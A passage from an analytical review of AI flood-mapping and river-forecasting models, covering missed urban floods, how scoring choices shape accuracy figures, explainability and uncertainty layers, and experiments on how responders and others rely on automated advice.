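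The online version processes a flood in about 30 seconds, but the images it needs usually arrive two to three days after the satellite takes them, long after a coordinator has had to send the boats.

### Fields and streets

The size of the errors depends heavily on what the water covers. Scored against Copernicus, the model had an IoU of 52 per cent on cropland, 45 per cent on wetland and 41 per cent on grassland. In built-up areas and under trees it was 4 per cent. The built-up figure was no higher than 12 per cent for any type of flood.

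This has physical causes. At 30-metre resolution, one pixel in a town mixes water with roofs, tarmac and shadow, and an optical sensor can't detect water through a canopy. One of the clean-up filters adds to the errors under trees. It deletes flood marks wherever a measure of green vegetation exceeds 0.7, which removes false alarms over dense growth but also any real flood that the model finds there.

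Still, the 4 per cent figure is weaker evidence about towns than it looks. The Copernicus service masks dense towns and forests, and Kolluru and colleagues don't mention excluding the masked pixels from the scoring. If those pixels were scored as dry, any real flooding the model detected there counted as a false alarm. The figure shows that the two maps almost never agree in towns, but not how much of the flooding either map captured. For towns and forests, Kolluru and colleagues recommend using radar products such as the Copernicus service or having people interpret sharper images, but the Copernicus service has gaps in those same areas.

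Measuring recall in towns requires hand-drawn labels. Lee and Li used such labels to test three kinds of network on UrbanSARFloods, a radar dataset with 20-metre pixels that covers 18 floods. The networks received more data than the Copernicus service does: the strength of the radar echo before and after each flood, the coherence that tends to fall when water surrounds buildings, and a map of settlements. Lee and Li trained each network ten times and tested it in Weihui in China, Jubba in Somalia and Nova Kakhovka in Ukraine.

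In Weihui, the U-Net's recall averaged 91 per cent on open land and 32 per cent in urban areas. At the urban rate, if 100 equal town blocks were under water and the map either marked or missed each one whole, it would mark 32 as flooded and miss 68.

| Test area | Missed per 100 flooded blocks of open land | Missed per 100 flooded town blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Weihui | 9 | 68 |
| Jubba | 2 | 37 |
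| Nova Kakhovka | 25 | 40 |

The map of Weihui would show 68 flooded town blocks as dry. If 200 people live in each block, that is 13,600 people. The other two networks would have missed 73 and 76 blocks. The ten U-Nets differed only in the random part of their training, but their recall in urban Weihui had a standard deviation of six percentage points, so two equally defensible versions could easily differ by six in every 100 flooded blocks.

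The map's flood marks were much more reliable than its blanks. The U-Net's precision in urban Weihui was 69 per cent, so it would mark about 46 blocks, 32 of them flooded. A crew sent to a marked block would have a better than two-in-three chance of finding water. But the earlier calculation showed that, at that recall, an unmarked block is almost as likely to be flooded as one chosen at random.

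Weihui was the worst of the three areas, so it would be wrong to treat 32 per cent as normal for towns. Recall was lower in towns than on open land for all three networks in all three areas, but towns weren't worse on every measure. In Nova Kakhovka, the U-Net's IoU was 48 per cent in urban areas and 43 per cent on open land, because nearly half of what it marked as flooded on open land was not.

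Part of that gap may come from the training labels. People drew the labels for the test areas, but the training labels came from a rule that marked built-up land as flooded if coherence had dropped by more than 0.3. A flooded street with a smaller drop was labelled dry, so the networks were trained to leave such streets blank. Better labels might recover some of the missing blocks, but not streets where the radar signal doesn't change.

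The model also misses small flooded patches more often than large ones. When Kolluru and colleagues grouped floods by the area of each connected patch, recall against Copernicus rose from 69 per cent for patches under a tenth of a square kilometre to 86 per cent for those between 10 and 100 square kilometres. Against OPERA, it rose from 25 to 68 per cent. A tenth of a square kilometre is about ten city blocks, so a flooded neighbourhood can easily fall into the group the model misses most often. Farajpoor and Narimani found that errors concentrated near the water's edge, where one row of houses is flooded and the next is dry.

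### Scoring the Copernicus service in a town

The coordinator's map comes from the Copernicus service, so that service's accuracy in towns matters more here than any research model's. The evaluation by Wagner and colleagues can't establish that accuracy, because their reference data came mainly from the same radar images, which may show little of the floodwater in dense streets.

The treatment of unobserved ground affects the scores far more in a town than it did in the invented valley. Suppose a town covers 1,000 pixels, 300 of them flooded. The service masks 800 pixels, including 260 of the flooded ones. The other 40 flooded pixels are in parks and along the riverbank, and the service finds 32 of them.

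An evaluator who leaves out the masked pixels will report a recall of 32 out of 40, or 80 per cent, but the map shows only 32 out of 300, or 11 per cent, of the town's flooding. Both figures are correct, and the 80 per cent is useful to an engineer improving the algorithms. It could badly mislead a coordinator, though, because it describes the parts of the town where the fewest people live.

Models that try to map flooding in towns give a rough guide to how much of it satellite radar can find. A NASA model's recall averaged 46 per cent against the hand-drawn labels in *Urban Flood Observations*, and recall for the networks tested by Lee and Li ranged from 24 to 67 per cent. The Copernicus service lacks the coherence data that those networks had, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

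### Forecasts of the largest floods

Errors in forecast flood extent can start at an earlier step, in the river model. If the model predicts too low a river level, the flood map calculated from it will be blank or too small.

Google runs a global river forecasting system that covers more than 80 countries. In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) rescored the published results of its first version at 5,065 river gauges. They questioned Google's original evaluation, arguing that a 10-year flood is hardly extreme and that comparing the system only with the Copernicus programme's global forecasts is not enough. They also objected to the flow level that counted as a flood and the timing error allowed, and changed both when rescoring.

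Google's researchers calculated separate flood thresholds for the model and for the real river. For example, a river's true 10-year flood might be 1,000 cubic metres per second, while the model's is 700 because it always underestimates flow. If the river reaches 1,050 and the model predicts 720, the prediction counts as a hit under the model's threshold but would be a miss under the river's.

Which of these is fair depends on how the forecast is used. If the system sounds an alarm whenever the model passes its own 10-year level, people would have been warned in this example. But a mapmaker who used the predicted flow of 720 to work out which streets would flood would make the flooded area much too small. So Li and colleagues have the stronger argument on hazard maps, but their case against using the model's own threshold for simple alerts is weaker.

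Google's researchers had counted a hit if the model and the river passed their thresholds within two days of each other, but Li and colleagues required both to do so on the same day.

| Size of flood | Missed, Google's scoring | Missed, stricter scoring | False warnings, Google's scoring | False warnings, stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 94% | 68% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 95% | 79% | 98% |
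| 100-year | 86% | 94% | 83% | 99% |

The columns for false warnings give the share of warnings that were wrong. All figures are for nowcasts, which estimate the current day's flow, and Li and colleagues expect real forecasts to do worse.

Kolluru and colleagues cite this study as finding that the system misses over 90 per cent of extreme floods, which is correct under the stricter scoring. They also say that the median F1 score for 5-year floods fell from about 0.42 to below 0.20 because the thresholds changed. In the study itself, the same-day rule produces that fall, even with Google's thresholds unchanged.

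The same-day rule is harsh because it counts a prediction one day early as both a missed flood and a false warning, even though the prediction would still help a town. Li and colleagues reply that in a nowcast a two-day error can mean announcing a flood that has already happened, but that applies only to late predictions, and the rule penalises early ones just as much. The figures for 100-year floods are less certain than the rest because such a flood had been recorded on only about 260 of the rivers.

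The argument over scoring makes little difference for the largest floods, however. Even under Google's rules, the system missed 86 of every 100 floods at the 100-year level. It outperformed the Copernicus programme's global forecasts under both kinds of threshold. But as Li and colleagues point out, many places have local models that often do better than a global one, and a system can outperform a weak alternative and still be unreliable.

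Another new global river model shows why false warnings and missed floods need separate figures. *AIFL* (2026) used same-day matching with separate thresholds. At least 85 per cent of the floods the model predicted were real for return periods of up to five years, and it gave no false warnings for rarer floods. But a model can achieve such high precision by predicting very few floods, and precision does not measure how many it missed.

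Google has since replaced the version that Li and colleagues tested. According to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, the number of river gauges in the training data rose from 5,680 to nearly 16,000. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the version now in operation. At rivers with gauges in the training data, its forecasts six days ahead were about as good as the old version's estimates for the current day, while at rivers without them the gain was one day.

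Google's researchers had commented on a draft of the critical study, but Cohen and colleagues don't take up its argument. They score the new version mainly by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares the model's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the river's average flow:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect model scores 1, and the constant guess scores 0. The new version's median score was 0.83 for the current day at gauged rivers. The score covers every day in the record, and rivers are nowhere near flood level on most days, so a high score doesn't show how many 50-year floods the system would predict. Adding forecasts from an AI weather model improved the timing of the predicted rises and falls but made the predictions vary less. This is of some concern because a forecast with smoother peaks will cross a high threshold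 less often, even if it is more accurate on an ordinary day.

### What one accuracy figure hides

Kolluru and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 90 per cent against Copernicus. The map of Myanmar had an accuracy of 93 per cent and an F1 score of 0.24, while the map of Mozambique had an accuracy of 81 per cent and an F1 score of 0.84. Choosing between them on accuracy would favour the much worse map, because accuracy counts correctly classified dry land and can be high even when the flooded area is mapped badly.

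Cloud can inflate recall in a similar way. In the Philippine flood, cloud and its shadow hid 56 per cent of the scene, but the reported recall was 99 per cent. The software had removed the hidden pixels before the model ran, so recall was measured only on the visible 44 per cent. If flooding was equally common under the cloud, the map showed about 43 per cent of all the flooding in the scene. Tropical cyclones combine heavy cloud with flooded vegetation, and the mean F1 score for the seven in the study was 0.56, compared with 0.69 for river floods.

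Flash floods scored about the same as cyclones, at 0.55, but that is the average of only three events: the floods in the United Arab Emirates (0.33), Valencia (0.50) and Henan, China (0.81). On cropland, the model did better in flash floods than in any other kind of flood, with an IoU of 63 per cent, but on grassland its IoU was 3 per cent. The type of land flooded seems to have mattered at least as much as the speed of the flood. Timing is a stronger reason to distrust maps of flash floods, since the water may drain away before a satellite passes. Forecasts of fast floods are also weak. Cohen and colleagues found their model least accurate in dry regions, where rivers rise and fall quickly.

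Mapping errors in towns affect rescue most, because a small part of the flooded area can hold most of the people. In Weihui, recall was 91 per cent outside towns and 32 per cent in them. If a town made up a tenth of the flooded land but held 70 per cent of the people on it, these rates would give a recall of 85 per cent by area (0.9 × 91 + 0.1 × 32) but about 50 per cent by population (0.3 × 91 + 0.7 × 32). A product sheet could then accurately report 85 per cent recall for a map that shows dry land where about half the people in the flood are.

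## Tests of explanations and uncertainty layers on the models themselves

Recall is an average over past floods, so the coordinator can't use it to work out which of the blank streets in the western district are under water this morning. Some developers now add layers that describe a model's output place by place, which seems closer to what the coordinator needs. These layers come in four main kinds.

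| Layer | What it shows | A question it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The parts of the image that raised the flood score | Did this mark come from the street or from the river beside it? |
| Credit by data source | How much radar, infrared and other inputs each added to the score | Did the result depend on a sensor that works in this weather? |
| Concepts | The learned patterns behind a result, with example images | Is this place like the ones in the training data? |
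| Uncertainty layer | How close the call was | Which places should someone check first? |

All four describe the model's calculation and add no new observation of the street, so a layer can describe the calculation perfectly even when the result is wrong. Researchers have done much less to test whether a layer helps anyone find the map's errors than whether it describes the calculation accurately.

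### Heat maps

The most common way to make a heat map is Grad-CAM. An image network turns its input into a stack of feature maps, each of which responds to a pattern such as a dark patch or an edge. For each value in a feature map, Grad-CAM calculates the gradient, which is how much the flood score would change if that value rose slightly. It averages the gradients across each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

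Sanderson, Mao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explainable Deep Semantic Segmentation for Flood Inundation Mapping* that Grad-CAM's averaging can highlight places that the model didn't use. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 at a field and at a car park, with gradients of +3 and −1. The field raised the flood score and the car park lowered it, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and colours both places equally. Sanderson and colleagues tried HiResCAM as an alternative, which multiplies each value by its own gradient and gets 3 for the field and −1 for the car park. They judged HiResCAM more faithful based only on looking at the pictures.

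*Explainable Flood Segmentation on Sentinel-1 SAR Imagery* (Banerjee and Daou, 2026) evaluates Grad-CAM heat maps for two networks that detect floods in radar images, a U-Net and a newer design called SegFormer. The brightest pixel of the heat map fell inside the real flood in 20 of 27 test images for the U-Net and in 18 for SegFormer. Banerjee and Daou recommend the U-Net for communicating flood boundaries to emergency responders partly because of this result, but a difference of two images is weak evidence. The test also doesn't separate errors in the explanation from errors in the model. If a network marks a flood because of a shadow next to it, an accurate heat map will highlight the shadow, and the test will count that as a miss.

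A deletion test avoids that problem. The researchers erase pixels from the image, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and record how fast the model's confidence falls. If the heat map is faithful, confidence falls quickly. SegFormer did slightly better than the other network on this test, and the two were nearly equal when the researchers instead added pixels to a blank image.

One of their pictures, from the 2016 monsoon flood in Assam, matters more to a responder than any of these scores. SegFormer wrongly marked a large flood at a junction of river channels, and its heat map was intense there. The heat map correctly showed what had produced the mark, but a coordinator who took a bright heat map as a sign of a reliable result would have been especially confident in this false alarm.

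Another way to make a heat map is to replace one patch of the image at a time with a filler and record how much the flood probability drops. Grey is a fairly neutral filler in a photograph, but in a radar image every brightness has a physical meaning. The darkest value looks like calm water, so using it as filler may make the patch look flooded. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, varied the size and shape of the patches and compared five kinds of filler on radar flood detection. The resulting heat maps could contradict one another. A control room would normally receive only one of them, with no sign that a different filler could have produced a different map.

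### Crediting the data sources

Lee and Li's method, ADAGE, assigns credit for a model's output to whole data sources, which specialists can judge more easily than patches of colour. If a model finds water under thick cloud and ADAGE gives most of the credit to visible light, something has probably gone wrong in training.

The method starts by sorting the input channels into groups. In the cloud test, Lee and Li had two radar channels, three visible colours and one near-infrared band, which made three groups. They then calculated each group's contribution to the water score at each pixel, using the Shapley value. This comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds on average, over every order in which they could join. The Channel-Group SHAP version treats the groups as players:

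φ(g) = Σ w(S) × [ f(S ∪ {g}) − f(S) ], where w(S) = |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!

F is the set of all groups, and f(S) is the model's water score for the pixel when only the groups in S are switched on. The sum is over every set S that excludes g. With three groups, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one group, and 1/3 when S contains two.

Take a pixel under thin cloud, with invented scores. Above zero means water.

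| Groups switched on | Water score |
|---|---|
| None | −3 |
| Radar | 0 |
| Infrared | −2 |
| Visible | −2 |
| Radar and infrared | 3 |
| Radar and visible | 1 |
| Infrared and visible | −1 |
| All three | 4 |

Radar adds 3 on its own, 5 when infrared is already present, 3 when visible light is, and 5 when both are. Its credit is the weighted sum 3/3 + 5/6 + 3/6 + 5/3 = 4. The same weighting gives infrared a credit of 2 and visible light a credit of 1. The three credits add up to 7, the full rise from −3 to 4.

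The next step keeps only the order of the groups, here radar, infrared, visible, because the sizes of the credits are approximate. Lee and Li then compare this order with the groups that remote-sensing knowledge says should matter. For water under cloud, their stricter standard expects radar alone, so a pixel scores 1 if radar comes first and 0 otherwise. The other standard applies where the near-infrared reading is low, which suggests thin cloud, and expects radar and infrared in the top two places. Each expected group in the top two earns the fraction of groups ranked at or above it that were expected, and the sum is divided by two. The pixel above scores 1 on both standards. A pixel ranked visible, radar, infrared would score 0 on the stricter standard and (0 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.25 on the other. A model's alignment score is the average over its pixels.

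The weak point, as with the patches, is how a group is "switched off". A network can't run with a channel missing, so Lee and Li replace the absent group with its average value. This assumes that the groups vary independently, but under cloud they don't. Thick cloud is bright in both visible and infrared light, so a cloudy infrared reading paired with an average visible one would have been rare in the network's training data. Lee and Li therefore advise caution in reading the credits.

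### The same map for different reasons

Researchers trained five kinds of network ten times each on paired radar and optical images from 18 floods, and tested them on the cloud-covered areas.

| Network | IoU | Alignment, radar expected | Spread between copies (standard deviation) | Alignment, radar and infrared expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 84% | 55% | 24 points | 99% |
| U-Net++ | 84% | 78% | 15 points | 99% |
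| U-Net | 84% | 78% | 13 points | 98% |
| PyramidMamba | 86% | 84% | 11 points | 96% |
| SMAGNet | 85% | 91% | 10 points | 99% |

The five models are almost equally accurate, but their alignment on the stricter standard ranges from 55 to 91 per cent. A random ranking would score 33 per cent.

Some of that range is harmless, because Lee and Li's stricter standard covers every correctly mapped water pixel under cloud, including thin cloud. A model therefore loses points for relying mainly on infrared even where infrared works. SegFormer's score of 55 per cent doesn't mean that it relied on the wrong data for the other 45 per cent. Lee and Li also designed the top-scoring model, SMAGNet, themselves.

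The differences between copies of the same network are harder to dismiss. Lee and Li picked out three copies that had the same design, settings and training data and drew similar flood maps. In one, radar received the most credit at nearly every correctly mapped water pixel. In another, infrared came first at up to a fifth of these pixels, mostly under thin cloud. In the third, visible light came first at around a tenth or more and tended to do so under thick cloud, where a visible-light camera records only the cloud.

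Lee and Li suspect that the third copy had learned a shortcut. Floods and thick cloud tend to occur together, so a model can use cloud as a clue to water. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this, because they split the images at random, so the test images show the same floods and weather as the training images. The shortcut would cause errors when clouds cover dry land or when a flood remains after the clouds clear. The average-value filler could also have produced some of the odd credit. Either way, this result is the strongest argument for testing explanations, because it revealed a possible fault that the IoU did not.

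The scores are harder to interpret in towns. Alignment in urban areas ranged from 80 to 93 per cent for the radar networks tested in Weihui, Jubba and Nova Kakhovka, and Lee and Li found no clear correlation between alignment and IoU. SegFormer was 93 per cent aligned in Nova Kakhovka, where it missed 55 of every 100 flooded town blocks, and 83 per cent aligned in Jubba, where it missed 33. On open land in Nova Kakhovka, all three networks were over 99 per cent aligned, but about half of the area they marked as flooded was dry.

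A further problem is that the standard for towns is based on the rule that produced the training labels. That rule used coherence and a map of settlements, so the standard treats reliance on them as correct. A high score therefore means that a network follows the rule, including in streets that the rule wrongly labels dry. A network that detected a flooded street by its unusually bright echo would lose points, even though this method is physically sound.

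### Alignment is scored only where the model is right

Lee and Li scored alignment only at pixels the model had marked correctly. In urban Weihui, the U-Net found 32 of every 100 flooded blocks and had an alignment score of 85 per cent. Because that score leaves out the 68 blocks the U-Net missed, it could be just as high if the U-Net had missed 90.

They made this choice because, although credits can be calculated for a missed pixel, nobody has a clear idea of what the right explanation for a wrong answer would look like. As a result, the score can't reveal missed floods, and nobody can calculate it during a flood, since knowing which marks are correct requires reference labels.

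Measuring alignment can help specialists choose between models before one goes into service, as Lee and Li propose. They treat low alignment as a reason to investigate, since the model may have found a shortcut or a real pattern that experts hadn't noticed. No responder took part in their study, so it can't show whether a credit map on the screen would lead a coordinator to a better decision. Banerjee and Daou's work has the same limitation. In their conference abstract, *Explainable Flood Mapping from Sentinel-1 Imagery using CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2026), they say explainability builds trust for operational use, but they didn't measure trust. More trust would be a benefit only where the map deserved it, and finding out how explanations change people's reliance requires experiments with people.

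### Concepts and roof windows

In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a warning about a single result. They used drone images of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley and two networks, one that outlines floodwater and one that detects cars.

The method passes a result's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the units that contributed so that the total stays the same. Adding up the shares within each feature map gives a profile of how much each learned pattern counted. People can name a pattern by looking at the training images in which it counted most. Software then sorts the profiles of all the training examples into clusters, and the centre of each cluster is called a prototype. The flood network's prototypes included long narrow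 floods, wide flooded plains and small floods in streets. The car detector's prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurred vehicles.

The method flags a new result as an outlier when its profile is unlike that of its nearest prototype. In the main example, the detector had marked a window on a roof as a white car. The method flagged this detection because it relied far too heavily on a pattern that matched the side windows of white vehicles. A crew looking for people trapped in cars could use such a warning because it concerns one particular result, which they can confirm or reject by glancing at the photograph.

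But this is one example, and Heydari and colleagues don't report what share of the detector's mistakes the method flags or how often it flags a real car. Without those two numbers, nobody can tell how useful the warning is. When they deleted patterns in order of importance on 100 images, their explanations did much better than a random order, but so did Grad-CAM and plain gradients. They call the work a pilot study and did not test it with users. The method also can't flag a car that the detector missed, because a missed car has no box around it and so no profile to check.

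### Entropy

An uncertainty layer at least covers the blank places too. A common version takes the model's water probability p at each pixel and calculates its entropy in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent, half a bit when p is about 11 or 89 per cent, and 0 when p is 0 or 100 per cent.

Farajpoor and Narimani tested this on their small Prithvi model. Pixels with at least half a bit of entropy made up 5.5 per cent of the test images and contained 71 per cent of the errors. Out of every 100,000 pixels, this threshold would flag 5,500, of which about 1,540 would be wrong. About 660 of the remaining 94,500 would also be wrong. The flags are very useful to an analyst with an hour to spend on corrections.

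The uncertainty layer is less useful to the coordinator. Pixels within two pixels of the water's edge made up 7 per cent of the total but 68 to 76 per cent of the networks' errors, so much of what the layer flags is likely to be shoreline, which responders already know is approximate on a map. The error rate elsewhere was only 0.7 per cent, but that is an average over a lot of obviously dry land, so it can't be read as the chance that a particular blank street is flooded.

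Farajpoor and Narimani use entropy to rank pixels by how likely they are to be wrong, which it did well. They say that it does not give a probability of error and that low entropy "did not exclude failure".

Responders can act on a model's score as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the pixels it scores at 80 per cent really are water. The usual measure of calibration sorts pixels into bins by score and averages the gap between the score and the true share of water. On floods represented in the training data, the gap was 1.4 percentage points for the U-Net and 0.4 for the fine-tuned Prithvi model. On a flood in Bolivia that neither had trained on, the U-Net had the smaller gap, at 1.5 against 2.5 for Prithvi. Across all 11 floods, each tested with that flood left out of training, Prithvi again had the smaller gap, at 0.9 against 3.0 for the U-Net.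 Good calibration on one flood is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the next.

Small gaps can also be misleading. A model that gave every pixel in a scene an 11 per cent chance of water would have no gap if 11 per cent of the scene was water, but its map would be useless because it would not show where the water was.

Radar gives worse results. Banerjee and Daou found a gap of about 7 points for both of their networks, and both were systematically overconfident. The correlation between entropy and error was 0.44 for one and 0.46 for the other, so entropy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in error. In one Assam scene, SegFormer missed a large flooded plain, while its uncertainty lay along the boundary between water and land. The U-Net missed nearly everything in that scene but showed uncertainty across much of it, so its uncertainty layer would have been a better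 warning than SegFormer's.

### Why a confident miss doesn't show

Entropy depends only on p, and p depends only on the data that went into the model. If floodwater in a street does not change the radar signal, the model gives that street the same p as the dry street next to it, perhaps 2 per cent. Both streets then have an entropy of 0.14 bits, and the uncertainty layer shows low uncertainty for both. The layer also misses a flood that arrived after the satellite passed, because that flood is not in the data.

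Flooding in a built-up street can make the algorithm report less uncertainty when it wrongly classifies the street as dry. *Estimating ensemble likelihoods for the Sentinel-1 based Global Flood Monitoring product* (2023) describes how the Copernicus service's time-series algorithm defines its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 for a clear decision to 0.5 where flood and no flood are equally probable. When water standing against walls sends back a strong double-bounce echo, the echo may be, for example, fifty times as likely from land as from open water. With even starting odds, the flood probability is then 2 per cent and the uncertainty is 0.02. In such streets, the service's exclusion mask is the better warning because it applies whatever the uncertainty value.

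A model can estimate its uncertainty better if its training labels are correct. If a quarter of the streets with a given radar signal were flooded in the training data and labelled correctly, training would push the score for such streets towards 25 per cent and the entropy towards 0.81 bits, so they would show up as uncertain. But if a labelling rule calls the flooded streets dry, the model learns to mark them as dry with high confidence. *Overcoming "Physics Shock" in Earth Observation* (2026) reports a flood-depth model whose predicted uncertainty closely tracked its actual error, and suggests that agencies send drones to flooded urban areas that the model flags as uncertain because of double bounce. That is a sensible use of an uncertainty layer, but it doesn't replace random checks of areas the model confidently marks as dry.

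How common are confident misses? A study that set out to limit missed floods gives some idea. Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, used a statistical method that lowers the cut-off for marking water until the share missed falls below a target, here 10 per cent. They tuned the cut-off on n labelled images set aside for the purpose, and chose the highest one that satisfied

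(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

where R is the average share of labelled water missed per image. The added 1 allows for the small sample. If future images resemble the ones used for tuning, the expected share missed stays within the target.

They did this ten times, leaving out a different flood each time. In eight cases, no cut-off above zero met the target, including the lowest they tried, 1/512. With the 66 to 78 images they had, this means that on average more than 8 per cent of the labelled water in an image had a score under 0.2 per cent. Such pixels have an entropy of about 0.02 bits or less, so they would look as safe as dry land on an uncertainty layer. Those images also came from floods that the network had trained on. Although some of this may be labelling error, confident misses were clearly not rare in this network. The study covers one kind of network on one dataset, with rivers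 and lakes counted as water.

With the cut-off at zero, the map marks every usable pixel as flooded, so it misses no water but covers between 4 and 22 times the true area. In the other two cases, Somalia and Nigeria, the cut-off was just above zero and the maps still missed 17 and 20 per cent of the water, because the new floods didn't resemble the old ones closely enough.

Labelled images from the new flood were of limited help. Nisfer and colleagues repeated the tuning many times with different local images, and counted an attempt as a success if the cut-off was above zero and the target was met. With ten local images, 2 of 210 attempts succeeded, and with twenty, 12 of 150 did, all of them in Paraguay. With fifty, 24 of 30 attempts in Paraguay succeeded, though the maps had a median IoU of only 0.27. No attempt in India or the United States produced a cut-off above zero. An emergency coordinator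 also won't have fifty hand-labelled images of a new flood by the next morning.

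## Experiments on how people rely on automated advice and its explanations

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether explanations change what responders do with a hazard map, for floods or any other hazard. To test this, researchers could give duty officers a flood map with a known error, include an explanation for half of them, and record where each officer sent the boats. All the officers would have the same gauges, emergency calls and boats. The existing evidence is indirect because it comes from other tasks, other people or other kinds of advice.

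The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If 60 per cent of officers with the plain map left a flooded district without a boat, and the explanation raised that to 75 per cent, about 150 officers in each group, making one decision each, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Zhong and Xu recruited 322 Chinese emergency officials for an experiment on AI recommendations, so finding enough officers is possible.

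The closest experiment with actual hazard maps is in *Agentic Hazard Mapper* (2026). In it, 24 people with little or no experience of such maps viewed one flood map drawn by a municipality and one drawn by an AI system, answered questions about what the maps showed, and said which they preferred. The experiment tested whether people can read an AI-made map, but it did not ask them to decide where to send help.

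### Experiments set in emergencies

Zhong and Xu studied what makes officials adopt an AI recommendation by varying how closely its reasoning matched the way officials think ("cognitive congruence") and how much empathy it expressed. Congruence had a strong effect on adoption, while empathy had a weaker, separate effect. They argue that officials worry about being held liable, and that reasoning like their own helps them defend the decision.

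Zhong and Xu's result is a reason to be careful with explanations on flood maps. A note such as "no flood detected, no change in radar signal" resembles a flood officer's own reasoning and would look reasonable at an inquiry. But software could attach the same note to a flooded street where the radar signal didn't change. Zhong and Xu varied congruence and empathy, not whether the advice was correct, so their result can't show how often officials would adopt bad advice.

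An online experiment planned for 420 people in a disaster-prone community includes mistaken advice, but it studies members of the public rather than emergency responders. Participants see a hurricane alert from either an AI or a person, giving either the correct shelter or a wrong address that local people should recognise. They then say how likely they are to follow it. The researchers expected mistakes to reduce trust in the AI more than trust in a person. They had no results when they presented the design in July 2025, and the experiment would record intentions rather than actions.

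*Structured AI decision-making in disaster management* compared an AI system with 61 people (12 stakeholders in disaster management, 30 volunteers and 19 disaster victims). They judged whether social media posts were informative, what kind of need the posts concerned and how severe the damage was. They then judged damage to buildings in satellite and drone images. The AI system chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, while the three groups averaged between 61 and 66 per cent.

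The participants saw the raw posts and images but never the AI's output, so the study can't show whether they would have relied on it. The accuracy comparison also favours the AI because, to simplify training, the researchers had relabelled minor damage in the satellite images as major damage. A relief worker who saw a few missing roof tiles had to choose between "no damage" and "major damage", and only the second counted as correct. The AI had learned this convention from tens of thousands of labelled examples.

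The same materials could have made a good test of over-reliance. The classifier behind the AI system's judgements correctly labelled only 47 per cent of the destroyed buildings in the drone images. If half of the participants had seen its labels, the researchers could have counted how often those participants accepted "no damage" when the image showed a destroyed building.

In a small student project, *Interoperability for Human-AI Teaming and Decision-Making in Extreme Contexts*, King gave 87 people three emergency scenarios in which they could take an AI's suggestion, take a human's or modify the advice. When the AI was highly reliable and gave a rationale, about half took its suggestion unchanged in all three scenarios, although it was the worse option. People who had an unreliable AI with no rationale were the least likely to accept its advice. Because the two groups differed in both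 reliability and rationale, comparing them doesn't show the effect of the rationale alone. King doesn't report that the participants were emergency workers.

King also asked people how much they trusted AI. The rank correlation between trust and choosing the AI's suggestion was 0.32, so trust accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in people's choices. This matters for other studies because researchers often measure reliance through behaviour but usually measure trust by asking, according to *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 experimental studies. An explanation that raises trust scores may have little effect on where responders send boats. People can also rely too much on an aid without overrating it, as Skitka's students did when they followed wrong instructions from an aid whose accuracy they underestimated.

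In the best-known emergency experiment, now ten years old, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 26 people meet a guide robot in an ordinary task, then set off fire alarms and filled the area with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, although half had watched it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. In follow-up trials, some people followed it even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers could deter people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

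The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists reasons other than trust for following the robot. The students may have known that they were in no danger, felt they should be polite, or thought that they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Politeness would not explain a coordinator's reliance on a map. Only 13 people had seen the robot fail, and although all 13 followed it, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of such people who would refuse is about 21 per cent. Still, the result counts against assuming that control room staff who have seen one bad map will distrust the next.

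| Experiment | Participants | Was the advice ever wrong? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations | 322 emergency officials | Not one of the factors varied | Adoption |
| Shelter alerts (design only) | 420 members of the public | Yes | Stated trust and intentions |
| Disaster posts and images | 61 stakeholders, volunteers and victims | Participants saw no advice | Accuracy |
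| Emergency scenarios | 87 people | Yes | Choices and stated trust |
| Evacuation robot | 26 people in the main trial | Yes, in follow-up trials | Whether people followed |

Among the participants, the officials most resemble a coordinator, and the smoke and alarms come closest to actual time pressure. None of the experiments combined working responders, urgency and wrong advice, or put anyone's safety at stake.

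### Do explanations help people spot wrong advice?

Most experiments on explanations of automated advice use everyday or office tasks, where researchers can recruit hundreds of people and know the right answers. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Much of the later dispute is about how widely that result applies.

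*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to using a flood map that credits its data sources. It asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI model gave a verdict on each price based on the car's photographs and written specifications. Half of the participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Separately, half received written reasons. The AI was right for 75 per cent of the cars.

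| What participants saw | Accepted the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| No written reasons | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written reasons | 74.6% | 37.7% |

The separate verdicts led people to accept more good advice and catch fewer errors. Written reasons also raised acceptance of good advice, and the small drop in errors caught could have been due to chance. Neither addition made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

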